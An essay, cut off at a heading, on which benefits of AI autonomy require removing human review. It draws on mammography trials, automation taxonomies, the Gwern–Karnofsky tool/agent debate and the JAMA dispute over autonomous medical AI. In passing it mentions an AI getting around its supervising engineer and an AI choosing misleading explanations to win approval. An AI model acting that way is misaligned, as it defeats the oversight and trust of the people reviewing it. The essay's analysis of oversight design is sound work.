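# Which claimed benefits of AI autonomy require removing the human

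## What it means to remove the human, and how to measure the gain

An AI system acts autonomously when its output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. A trading program that places its own orders acts autonomously, and so does a driverless taxi. A program that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray for a doctor to review does not. Advocates of autonomy point to gains in accuracy, speed, safety, cost and capability. Some of these gains come from the AI's predictions, so a person who consults the AI before deciding gets them too. Others appear only when the AI's output takes effect without waiting for a person's decision.

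Breast cancer screening shows how easily people confuse the two. In March 2026 several New York hospital heads discussed AI at a public forum, which Radiology Business covered in *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace…*. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said the AI his hospitals use on mammograms is "actually better than human beings". For a woman not at high risk, he said, a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Mitchell Katz, who runs the city's public hospitals, asked whether there was any reason not to press for rules that let AI read images "without a radiologist". Radiologists would then give a second opinion on the scans the AI flags.

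Showing that AI reads scans "better than human beings" doesn't show that hospitals should read them "without a radiologist", because radiologists could also use the same AI. If radiologists using the AI do better than the AI alone, then the AI's lead over unaided radiologists is not a reason to remove the radiologists.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the images and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Because nearly every scan had all three readings, the researchers could work out what any combination of the three readers would have found.

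| First readers | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 1,556 | 1,295 |
| The AI alone | 246 | 861 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 1,716 | 1,447 |

The AI alone looks like a good replacement for two unaided radiologists because it finds almost as many cancers with 47% fewer recalls. Compared with one radiologist using the same AI, it misses 15 cancers that the pair finds but spares 680 healthy women a recall, which is about 45 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Whether removing the last radiologist is a gain therefore depends on how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth and on the cost of the radiologist's time.

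Two features of the trial make its results harder to interpret. Dembrower and colleagues had set the AI's threshold for flagging a scan to suit its pairing with a radiologist. The AI might have done better alone with a lower threshold, finding more cancers but also prompting more recalls. Radiologists also still decided every recall, even where the AI was the only first reader. The AI alone cleared the normal scans, some 52,400, which no doctor would have opened. Katz's proposal would divide the work in the same way.

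### Four designs

A person can be positioned at several points between an AI's output and its effect. The quickest way to find that point in a given system is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Design | What the AI does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Predicts, recommends or drafts; a person decides and acts | No action follows |
| Approval ("human in the loop") | Proposes an action and waits for consent | No action follows |
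| Supervised autonomy ("human on the loop") | Acts unless a person stops it | The action goes ahead |
| Full delegation | Acts, and nobody can intervene in the individual case in time | The action goes ahead |

Under full delegation, people can still set rules beforehand and audit the results afterwards. The border between supervised autonomy and full delegation depends as much on circumstances as on design. A system that allows two seconds for a veto, on a screen nobody is watching, is in effect fully delegated.

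*CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's (AMA) taxonomy of medical AI, makes similar distinctions for billing codes. At Level I, a physician must use judgement to implement or reject the software's recommendations. At Level II, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel the impending action, for instance by sounding an alert. At Level III, in an earlier AMA wording, the AI starts managing the patient's care and the physician must take the initiative to contest it. Whether Level III is supervised autonomy or full delegation depends on the physician's ability to contest the decision in time to change the outcome.

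*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which long predates current AI, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes its two parts. The first divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The second is a ten-level scale. At level 4 the computer suggests a single course of action. At level 5 it carries out that action only if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

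Distinguishing the stages is useful because a machine can do all of the acquiring and analysing without doing any of the deciding. Hornbæk and colleagues add that automating a decision, unlike automating an inference, builds in assumptions about costs and values. In the Stockholm trial, people built in those assumptions before it began by choosing a single threshold score, 53.4, at which a scan counted as abnormal.

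### Capability, workload and effect

Removing the human here means only that a system's output takes effect without a person. The word "autonomy" often also covers how capable the system is and how much of the work it does, but these three things can vary independently. A program may read scans better than any doctor and still only advise. A thermostat acts without a person all day, though it can do very little. An AI may spend hours on a long report without any help, but the report changes nothing until a reader acts on it.

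Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the separation from capability their central claim. An agent, in their usage, is AI software that can take actions in some environment, such as browsing the web or running code. They define its autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat this as a choice the developer makes. To show it, they hold the agent and its task fixed (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) and vary only the role of the user:

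- An operator plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

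These roles only partly match the four designs. With an approver, Feng and colleagues' agent goes ahead on its own with everything it does not class as consequential. That makes the arrangement a division of cases, in which a rule sends some decisions to the AI alone and others to a person, rather than an approval design. Much depends on the agent sorting its actions correctly, which they list as an open problem. The observer can halt everything but cannot block individual actions. The roles also describe a person's involvement in the work more than their control over its effect. Even the agent with only an observer ends by producing a report, and if a person then decides what to do about it, the AI has only given advice.

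The claim that autonomy is a design choice seems right, since the same model can run in any of the five roles. But the test that Feng and colleagues propose for finding an agent's level partly conflicts with this claim, because it also measures capability. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level, and a more capable agent needs less help. Because the test stops at the first pass, it can show that an AI is good enough alone, but not whether a person would have improved or worsened the result.

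*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures autonomy by how much the model controls what a program does. The scale runs from a model that has no influence on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. This also differs from whether the model's work takes effect without a person. A model could write and run code all day in a sealed test environment and hand the results to an engineer who decides whether to use them. Mitchell and colleagues worry that a system with that much freedom could get around the engineer. That is a reason to doubt that the design will hold, but the design still requires a person's decision before the results are used.

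### Splitting the gain in two

Let L stand for expected loss, the average cost of the errors that a way of deciding produces. Then:

L(human) − L(AI alone) = [L(human) − L(human with AI)] + [L(human with AI) − L(AI alone)]

The first bracket is the gain from advice, which is the improvement when a person who used to decide unaided decides with the AI's help. The second is the gain from removal, which is any further improvement when the same AI acts alone. Although the middle term cancels, writing it out is useful because neither gain can be calculated without measuring how people perform with the AI.

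In an invented example, an unaided person makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases, a person with the AI's advice makes 70, and the AI alone makes 60. Removing the human therefore avoids 10 more errors than keeping the human and adding the AI's advice. An advocate of autonomy can truthfully say that the AI alone cuts errors by 40%, but 30 of those 40 avoided errors can be avoided without removing the human.

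Now suppose the person and the AI divide the work better. The person stops rechecking what the AI does well and concentrates on the cases where it tends to fail, and together they make 50 errors. The gain from advice rises to 50, and the gain from removal becomes a loss of ten. The AI and the unaided person each perform as before, but removal is now a loss because the AI alone is being compared with a better team.

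The right comparison for an AI acting alone is the same AI in the best available design that keeps a person. Comparing it with a clumsy interface that nobody tried to improve overstates the gain from removing the person, while comparing it with an imaginary reviewer who never tires and weighs every piece of evidence perfectly understates it. The AI acting alone should also have its best available design, with its threshold set for working alone.

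A person who performs worse than an AI on average can still improve on it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example in which the human's loss is 0.75, the algorithm's is 0.5 and the combination's is 0.45. This can happen when the algorithm is weak on some kinds of case where the person is strong, and the person relies on it selectively. In this example, the algorithm's advice lowers the human's loss by 0.30, and removing the human raises the combined loss by 0.05.

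In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove that the gain from AI advice equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for the person's misuse of the AI's output. The result holds for a family of loss functions that includes squared error. The penalty is zero for an ideal reasoner, who can therefore never do worse for having seen the output. Real people can do worse, for example by counting the same evidence twice when they treat the AI's opinion as independent confirmation but it rests on test results they have already read.

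By the same algebra, the gain in accuracy from removing the human equals the misuse penalty (the accuracy lost when people mishandle the AI's advice) minus the value of what the person knows and the AI does not. This assumes that the AI acting alone makes the best use of its own information. Better training or a better interface can shrink the penalty, and giving the AI more of the person's information can shrink the knowledge gap. The gain therefore depends on the particular AI, the people and how they work together, and it can change when any of these does.

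A human's extra knowledge can help a lot even when it seems slight. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them examines a patient, a positive finding means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%, a level of confidence neither could reach alone.

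The loss of any design that uses a person must include that person's time and pay as well as errors. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, complain that research on human-AI teams usually leaves this out. A team passes the standard test, complementarity, if its loss is lower than both the human's and the AI's, even if it beats the AI only slightly after an hour's deliberation. In the invented example, suppose that reviewing 1,000 cases adds as much loss as 12 errors. The better division of labour then has a total loss of 62 against the AI's 60, so removing the human is better overall, even though the AI alone is less accurate.

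Measuring all three terms on real decisions is hard. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk-scoring formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and judges were shown the recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. This design identifies the difference in error rates between judges with and without the recommendation. It gives only upper and lower bounds for the formula acting alone, because nobody can observe what an arrestee who had to post cash bail would have done if released without it.

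Judges agreed with the formula in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 75% when they saw it, but their error rate did not change, so the gain from advice was roughly nil. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judges, whether or not they saw its advice, mainly because it required cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble. The gain from removing the judges was therefore negative.

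## The case for letting the AI act alone

Requiring a person to approve every action slows each one down, and the person may also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Advocates of autonomy use both points. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, starts with the delay, in response to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had pointed out that a program that finds the best action and carries it out could usually just display that action instead. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool and the kind that acts an agent, and he expected tools to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than agents.

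Gwern replies that people rarely want advice for its own sake. With a map, "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving", and a trader wants the profit, not excellent advice on a stock worth buying for a few microseconds. These are two different gains. A car that drives itself gives its passenger the hour back, even if it drives no better than a person following perfect directions. A trading program can make money that no adviser could, because the chance has gone before anyone reads the advice. Neither gain requires the AI to judge better than a person who consults it, so a comparison of error rates will miss both. (Gwern also argues that systems which act become more intelligent than systems which only advise, which is a separate claim.)

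### The slowest step

Gwern puts the point about time in terms of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process can never save more than the time that step takes. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time and the machine for the rest, making the machine *k* times faster speeds up the whole by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If a human accounts for a fraction *h* of the time each decision takes, speeding up the machine can't make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so improving the program can at most double the overall speed.

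| Person's share of the time | Most that a perfect machine can gain with the person kept | Gain from removing the person and leaving the machine as it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times faster | 1.1 times faster |
| 50% | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 1.1 times faster | 10 times faster |

As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the time a job takes. Suppose the AI works for nine minutes and a reviewer for one. Removing the reviewer saves a tenth of the time, which hardly seems worth the risk. Once the AI does its part in six seconds, the same reviewer takes up 91% of the time, and removing them makes the job 11 times faster. Gwern concludes that replacing the person brings a larger gain as the AI gets better, and that this gain may eventually justify using an AI that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper.

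The law limits how quickly a single case can get through, not how many cases get through. Ten reviewers working in parallel handle ten times as many cases as one, though each case still waits a minute, so an organization can raise volume by paying for more reviewers. A shorter wait is also not always worth having. Few borrowers would care whether a bank approved their loan in six seconds or sixty-six. Under supervised autonomy, the person adds delay only when they step in.

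Gwern extends the argument from time to errors, using airline pilots as one example. Human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents, and Gwern finds it unclear whether a pilot overseeing an autopilot makes a flight safer. That is unclear, and the accident figures can't settle it because they leave out the crashes that pilots averted. Human error would dominate the figures even if pilots prevented many more crashes than they caused.

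### The superset argument

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can report without acting, and it can also act when that would give a better result.

The mathematics is sound, since the best option in a large set is at least as good as the best option in any smaller set inside it. But this compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and a hospital or a bank has to choose between particular systems. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn where acting doesn't help and to stop acting there, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

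As an invented example, suppose that acting is worth one point more than advising in 90 cases out of 100, and 20 points less in the other ten. An agent that recognises all ten bad cases and only advises in them finishes 90 points ahead of a tool that always advises, while an agent that acts every time finishes 110 points behind. To beat the tool, the agent has to recognise at least six of the ten bad cases without also holding back in the good ones.

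The same proof can be used to argue for keeping the person. A doctor who sees an AI's recommendation can always follow it, so the best possible doctor with the AI does at least as well as the AI alone, leaving aside the doctor's time. This doctor is the ideal reasoner in Amin and colleagues' framework. Real doctors, like real agents, have to know when not to intervene. The proof therefore favours neither side, and the answer depends on how well real people and systems judge when to intervene.

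### Doctors who overrule a better AI

In medicine, four authors expect the doctor to be the worse judge. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. JAMA, the American Medical Association's own journal, published it in August 2026. They write that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five tasks:

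- eliciting medically relevant information
- drawing up the list of possible diagnoses
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines
- managing chronic diseases.

Doctors could use the same AI, so the case for removing them depends on the authors' further claim that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. They say a doctor who stays to correct the AI's errors is therefore "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They rely on medical studies and a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. In one of the medical studies, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scored 76%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The authors' forecast is more cautious than their title, since they expect superior autonomous AI to be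 ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030" (quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors too, and that the better the AI gets, the more likely a given correction is to be a mistake. As the AI improves, doctors must wrongly overrule it far less often for their checking to do net good. For example, suppose a doctor catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, the doctor removes 500 errors, and must wrongly overrule fewer than 500 of the 9,000 correct answers, or about one in 18. If the AI is wrong in only ten cases, the doctor removes five errors, and must wrongly overrule fewer than five of the 9,990 correct answers, or about one in 2,000.

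*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) gives two reasons to think doctors will miss that standard. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling. Doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill needed to check it, as has already happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

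But the arithmetic counts all errors equally. A doctor who stops one fatal dose and orders five needless blood tests has added a net four errors and still done good. Doctors may also learn to step in less often as the AI improves, or a hospital may limit their veto to the few mistakes that kill. And an AI that is better on average may still be worse in some kinds of case, which is how the weaker human in Donahue and colleagues' example improved on the algorithm. The essay's second claim is therefore a generalisation about how people have behaved in experiments so far, and a better design could make it false.

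The paper concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, as Medical Economics reports, and that a few recent studies still found physicians matching or beating AI, for example at diagnosing one form of irregular heartbeat. It also concedes that models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing and that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people. The paper exempts radiology from its case for autonomy; epocrates says it considers collaboration best there because AI alone has not reliably beaten the doctors. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, nevertheless wants AI to read scans without a doctor. But most of the models in the studies are already out of date, and the paper argues that researchers often tested them without any setup suited to the task, which would understate what AI can do.

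Two of the essay's four authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's thesis plausible, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. If so, that is a reason to be wary of the other essays too. A financial interest matters more in a forecast than in a trial report, because a forecast depends on which studies its authors choose to set aside.

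### The replies

The AMA's reply is mostly about responsibility. John Whyte, its chief executive, asked in Axios whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, and said it isn't. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which came out days after the essay, says doctors may hand over tasks but keep responsibility for judgement and for weighing each patient's circumstances and goals. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because an AI could diagnose better alone and the AMA could still want a physician to answer for the diagnosis. But if Emanuel is right about the errors that doctors add, that arrangement would lead to more wrong diagnoses, and the AMA needs some view of how many are acceptable. The AMA also has a stake in the question, since it represents the people whose work is at issue.

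The AMA's position has also become less absolute. At its 2026 annual meeting, delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". In October the AMA published a framework for AI that takes over clinical functions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that, under this framework, clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". An AI that did so could hold authority for a defined function, but never a licence to practise medicine.

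In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji uses research on hospital improvement to discuss what evidence would justify letting an AI act alone. That research distinguishes processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered. Over several decades, hospitals found that they could do better on the processes they measured without giving better care. Many of the studies in which AI outperforms doctors measure processes, often with simulated patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI adviser improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

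The objection is a good one, but it doesn't favour keeping the doctor. The Kenyan AI advised clinicians who still made the decisions, so the trial casts doubt on the benefit of AI advice but didn't measure the benefit of removing the clinician. Ranji does establish that nobody yet knows whether patients would be better off if the AI acted alone. Emanuel accepts much of this. He told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and blamed this on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. Hospitals can't easily get permission without evidence, which is itself hard to gather without permission. For diagnosis, they can get round this as the Stockholm mammography trial did, by recording what the AI would have decided alongside what the doctors decide. This works less well for treatment, where the evidence has the same gap as it does for the bail decisions in Wisconsin.

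Robert Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* ranks AI-aided physicians above AI-only care, but he concedes more than the AMA does. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a rejoinder from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, which quotes him as agreeing that an AI given "a curated set of facts" will often outperform doctors, and that doctors may hinder it. The three still disagree about whether AI can get the facts from a real patient, and about how much doctors contribute beyond diagnosis and treatment. Wachter compares doctors to doormen, who do more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object to the comparison because keeping doormen doesn't cause deaths.

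Both sides of that exchange tend to assume that whoever comforts the patient must also make the decisions. Prasad separates the two roles, imagining an AI paired with a local oncology nurse chosen for a good bedside manner. If that worked, patients could keep human company without a human checking the diagnosis. Wachter's point about what patients value would then support keeping people in the room, but it wouldn't settle who should decide.

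### Chess

Advocates of autonomy often cite chess, where human help to a computer went from an asset to a handicap. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were not even grandmasters relied mostly on the program and won by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People still contribute, mostly by preparing opening moves before the game, but no longer during play.

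According to the JAMA paper, as reported by Medical Economics, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat a computer in 2005, and AI alone had surpassed the best human-AI teams by 2017. The first date is a matter of record. The second holds only for serious games at normal time limits, and the last two depend on which contests one counts. Gwern's date of 2007 needn't conflict with the paper's 2017, because human slips could have decided more and more games for years before the best teams fell behind. But the ten-year gap suggests a slow change with no clear turning point, and Gwern cites no tournament results to establish the earlier date.

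Taken at face value, the paper's dates count against its general rule. If being better than humans alone were enough to make AI better than human-AI teams, the best teams should have fallen behind by about 2005, but they may not have done so until 2017. Chess supports the weaker claim that humans eventually have nothing to add once AI has a large and lasting lead over them.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case for the AI. Both players see the whole board, so the human has no private information to contribute, and every game ends with an undisputed result. A doctor, by contrast, may notice that a patient is frightened or is not taking the pills. In Amin and colleagues' terms, chess removes the value of the human's private information and leaves only the penalty for misusing the AI's advice.

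### When rivals remove people

Even someone who rejects all these arguments might expect autonomous AI to prevail. Gwern argues that some people will choose agents whatever the rest do, because preferences differ, and that firms and armies whose AI cannot act without a human will lose to those whose AI can. Gwern allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together may slow or stop this, "but the pressure will always be there".

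This is a prediction about which firms will survive, and it can come true even where removing the human does more harm than good. Suppose one firm keeps a reviewer, spends $10 on each case and causes $1 of harm, while a rival without a reviewer spends $6 and causes $8 of harm. The total cost per case is $11 with the reviewer and $14 without, so the reviewer is worth keeping. But if each firm pays for only a quarter of the harm it causes, the first firm's own costs are $10.25 and the rival's are $8, so the rival can charge less. The firm with the reviewer has lower costs only if firms pay for more than about 57% of the harm they cause.

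The competitive argument holds only if removing the human saves something that competition rewards, such as time in trading or wages in customer service. Enough of the harm must also fall on outsiders, or happen so rarely that a firm can grow for years before suffering any itself. Customers must not care enough about dealing with a person to pay for it. And there must be no government, insurer or treaty that can make every competitor keep a human, because a rule that binds everyone removes the advantage of going without one. Even where removing the human clearly saves time, the harm may soon fall on the firm itself. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a high-frequency trading firm whose losses mounted before its staff could work out what had gone wrong.

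For now, clinics in American medicine mostly have a financial reason to keep their doctors. epocrates notes that reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician, so a clinic that dropped its doctors would save their salaries but lose much of its income. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a bill for state legislatures that would change these incentives. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI with no human supervising each case. A company would move beyond a provisional licence once its AI did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". This standard doesn't compare the AI alone with the same provider using the AI, so an AI could meet it even where removing the doctor made care worse.

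The bill would also cap non-economic damages for companies in its trial scheme. Each company would name a physician as medical director, and the bill would shield that physician from automatic professional liability for the AI's outputs. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The AMA's liability brief, published that October, would instead assign responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm, so developers would be answerable for what they design. The bill could reduce what a company pays for the harm it causes, making the company more likely to gain from removing a doctor whom patients would be better off keeping.

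## The case for keeping AI advisory

Holden Karnofsky drew the distinction between tools and agents, which Gwern set out to rebut, in his 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the danger of powerful AI with the wrong aims. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the criticism, describes each kind of program in two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well, while an agent carries out the best action.

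If programmers can separate an AI's calculation from the action that follows it, an advisory tool's answer is exactly as good as an autonomous agent's. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software allowed this. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. Keeping the AI advisory does use the person's time and lose any right answers the person rejects, the two losses that advocates of autonomy stress. These losses may be small for a decision that can wait an hour and takes a minute to carry out.

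Karnofsky would start with human approval and let the AI gain autonomy one function at a time. A tool that needed more data would explain what it wanted to collect and why, and a person would review the proposal. Once experience had shown that a step worked as intended, programmers could let the AI skip review for that step.

### When the user can't check the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky that most software already acts without asking permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mix and a computer reallocates its own memory, because consulting a person would be more trouble than it was worth. But these are small, well-understood actions, and Karnofsky was worried about powerful systems.

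Yudkowsky's objection to the summary is harder to answer. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason would be a search through billions of move sequences. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no biologist could confirm by reading it that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers could require the AI to propose only plans that people understand, but it would then be choosing explanations for their effect on the reader, and a misleading explanation might have the desired effect.

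A person who approves a plan they can't evaluate adds little besides delay, but people can evaluate a plan without following its reasoning. For example, if a protein designed by an AI doesn't go straight into use, a laboratory can make it and test it on cells before any patient receives it. Advisory designs are therefore most useful where people can test a proposal safely and cheaply, and least useful where the only way to test it is to carry it out.

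By 2016 Karnofsky had lost some confidence in the idea. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once guessed the distinction explained why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the danger, but changed his mind as he got to know the field. A longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Modern training methods also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer. He still saw potential in tools, but thought they were more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

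The point about reinforcement learning concerns how developers build an AI, not how people should use it. A hospital can still require a doctor to approve every action of an AI that learned by acting. The loss of transparency matters more, because it leaves the doctor less informed when approving an action.

### What "fully autonomous" covers

Mitchell and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion than Karnofsky: "We find no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". They collected claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how the benefits and risks change as the model controls more of the program. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow with each increase in the model's control. For example, an agent with access to its owner's bank account can buy things for the owner, but it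 can also drain the account.

This is a reasoned judgement about the balance, without measurements of either side. The paper lists benefits that may grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for people with disabilities, and acknowledges that autonomy can bring "genuine benefits in specific contexts".

The conclusion of "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" applies only to the top of the paper's autonomy scale, where a model writes and runs new code beyond preset constraints. A trading program that follows fixed rules acts without approval thousands of times a day, but it isn't fully autonomous in this sense, and neither is an airbag. The conclusion is therefore compatible with large gains from removing the human in systems whose possible actions people have limited in advance. The paper's broader claim, that risk rises as users cede control, does apply to those systems.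 But the added risk justifies keeping the human only if it outweighs the gain from removal, and the paper offers no general estimate of whether it does.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) set a different limit. They oppose fully autonomous AI, which they define as AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, but they say they don't oppose autonomous AI in general. A driverless taxi that chooses its own route to the passenger's destination would not be fully autonomous by their definition. Both papers support limits on what an AI may do unsupervised, which is a weaker demand than having a person approve each action.

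### High automation with high control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that people can gain automation without giving up control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he criticises the ten-level scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used, because every step towards automation on it is a step away from control. He puts automation and control on separate axes instead.

| | Low automation | High automation |
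|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycles, pianos | Surgical robots, cameras |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

A surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise incisions, but the surgeon still decides where to cut. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, quotes the working rule that Shneiderman and the engineer Mica Endsley gave for such systems: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". The user sees what the machine is about to do, starts it and can intervene while it runs, but doesn't approve each movement. This keeps much of the machine's speed and saves much of the labour.

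McCarthy reports that critics consider cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots too simple to test the idea. The objection is fair, because a photographer can preview a picture at a glance, but a full preview of an AI agent's work on a thousand customer accounts might take as long to read as the accounts themselves. People can sometimes contribute earlier in the process instead. In a study of chemical compounds that McCarthy describes, chemists alone were right about 66% of the time and the machine alone about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided which data the machine gathered, accuracy rose to about 76%.

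Shneiderman also accepts that some machines must act without human control because there is no time for it. He wants these machines to be designed very carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies his framework more strictly and treats high automation with low control as a fault, citing trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before traders can react. The warning about trading is reasonable, but as a general rule it would also class airbags as faulty, and they couldn't protect anyone if they had to wait for a person's approval.

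People can die when operators have too little control over a machine or too much. The designers of Boeing's 737 MAX believed its automatic flight-control system could not fail. They left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. A car that a drunk driver can start gives that driver too much control. Shneiderman recommends ignition locks that require a breath test, and systems that stop train drivers from speeding round curves. In those cases the benefit comes from taking a decision away from a person, but a simple rule is enough, and the machine doesn't need much intelligence.

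### Tools that act

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two founders of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, have revived the phrase "tool AI" with a different meaning. They use it for any system that meets the safety standard for its tier. The institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) assigns tiers by how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one needs a safety audit. A system with two needs an approved estimate showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit. A system with all three needs a mathematical proof that it meets its specifications, including that people can always switch it off.

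A tool in this sense may act without approval. The institute gives driverless cars and trading bots as examples of strong autonomy, and counts lives saved on the roads among the benefits of tool AI. It claims that tools can deliver almost all the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Tegmark makes a similar claim in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, citing curing cancer as one example. Even if they are right, it wouldn't follow that advice delivers almost all the benefits. Advice can improve cancer diagnosis, but a car that only advises a driver can't travel empty to its next passenger.

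Aguirre's version is closer to Karnofsky's. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, he asks that people stay "deeply and centrally involved" and don't delegate important decisions. If a system does act by itself, he wants its developers to guarantee limits on what it can do, giving a probability of failure and a justification for that number. He calls the delay in curing diseases without AGI "a real cost", but argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still benefit. People who die of those diseases in the meantime won't benefit, so his argument depends on the danger being large enough to justify the wait.

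### Costs that accuracy scores leave out

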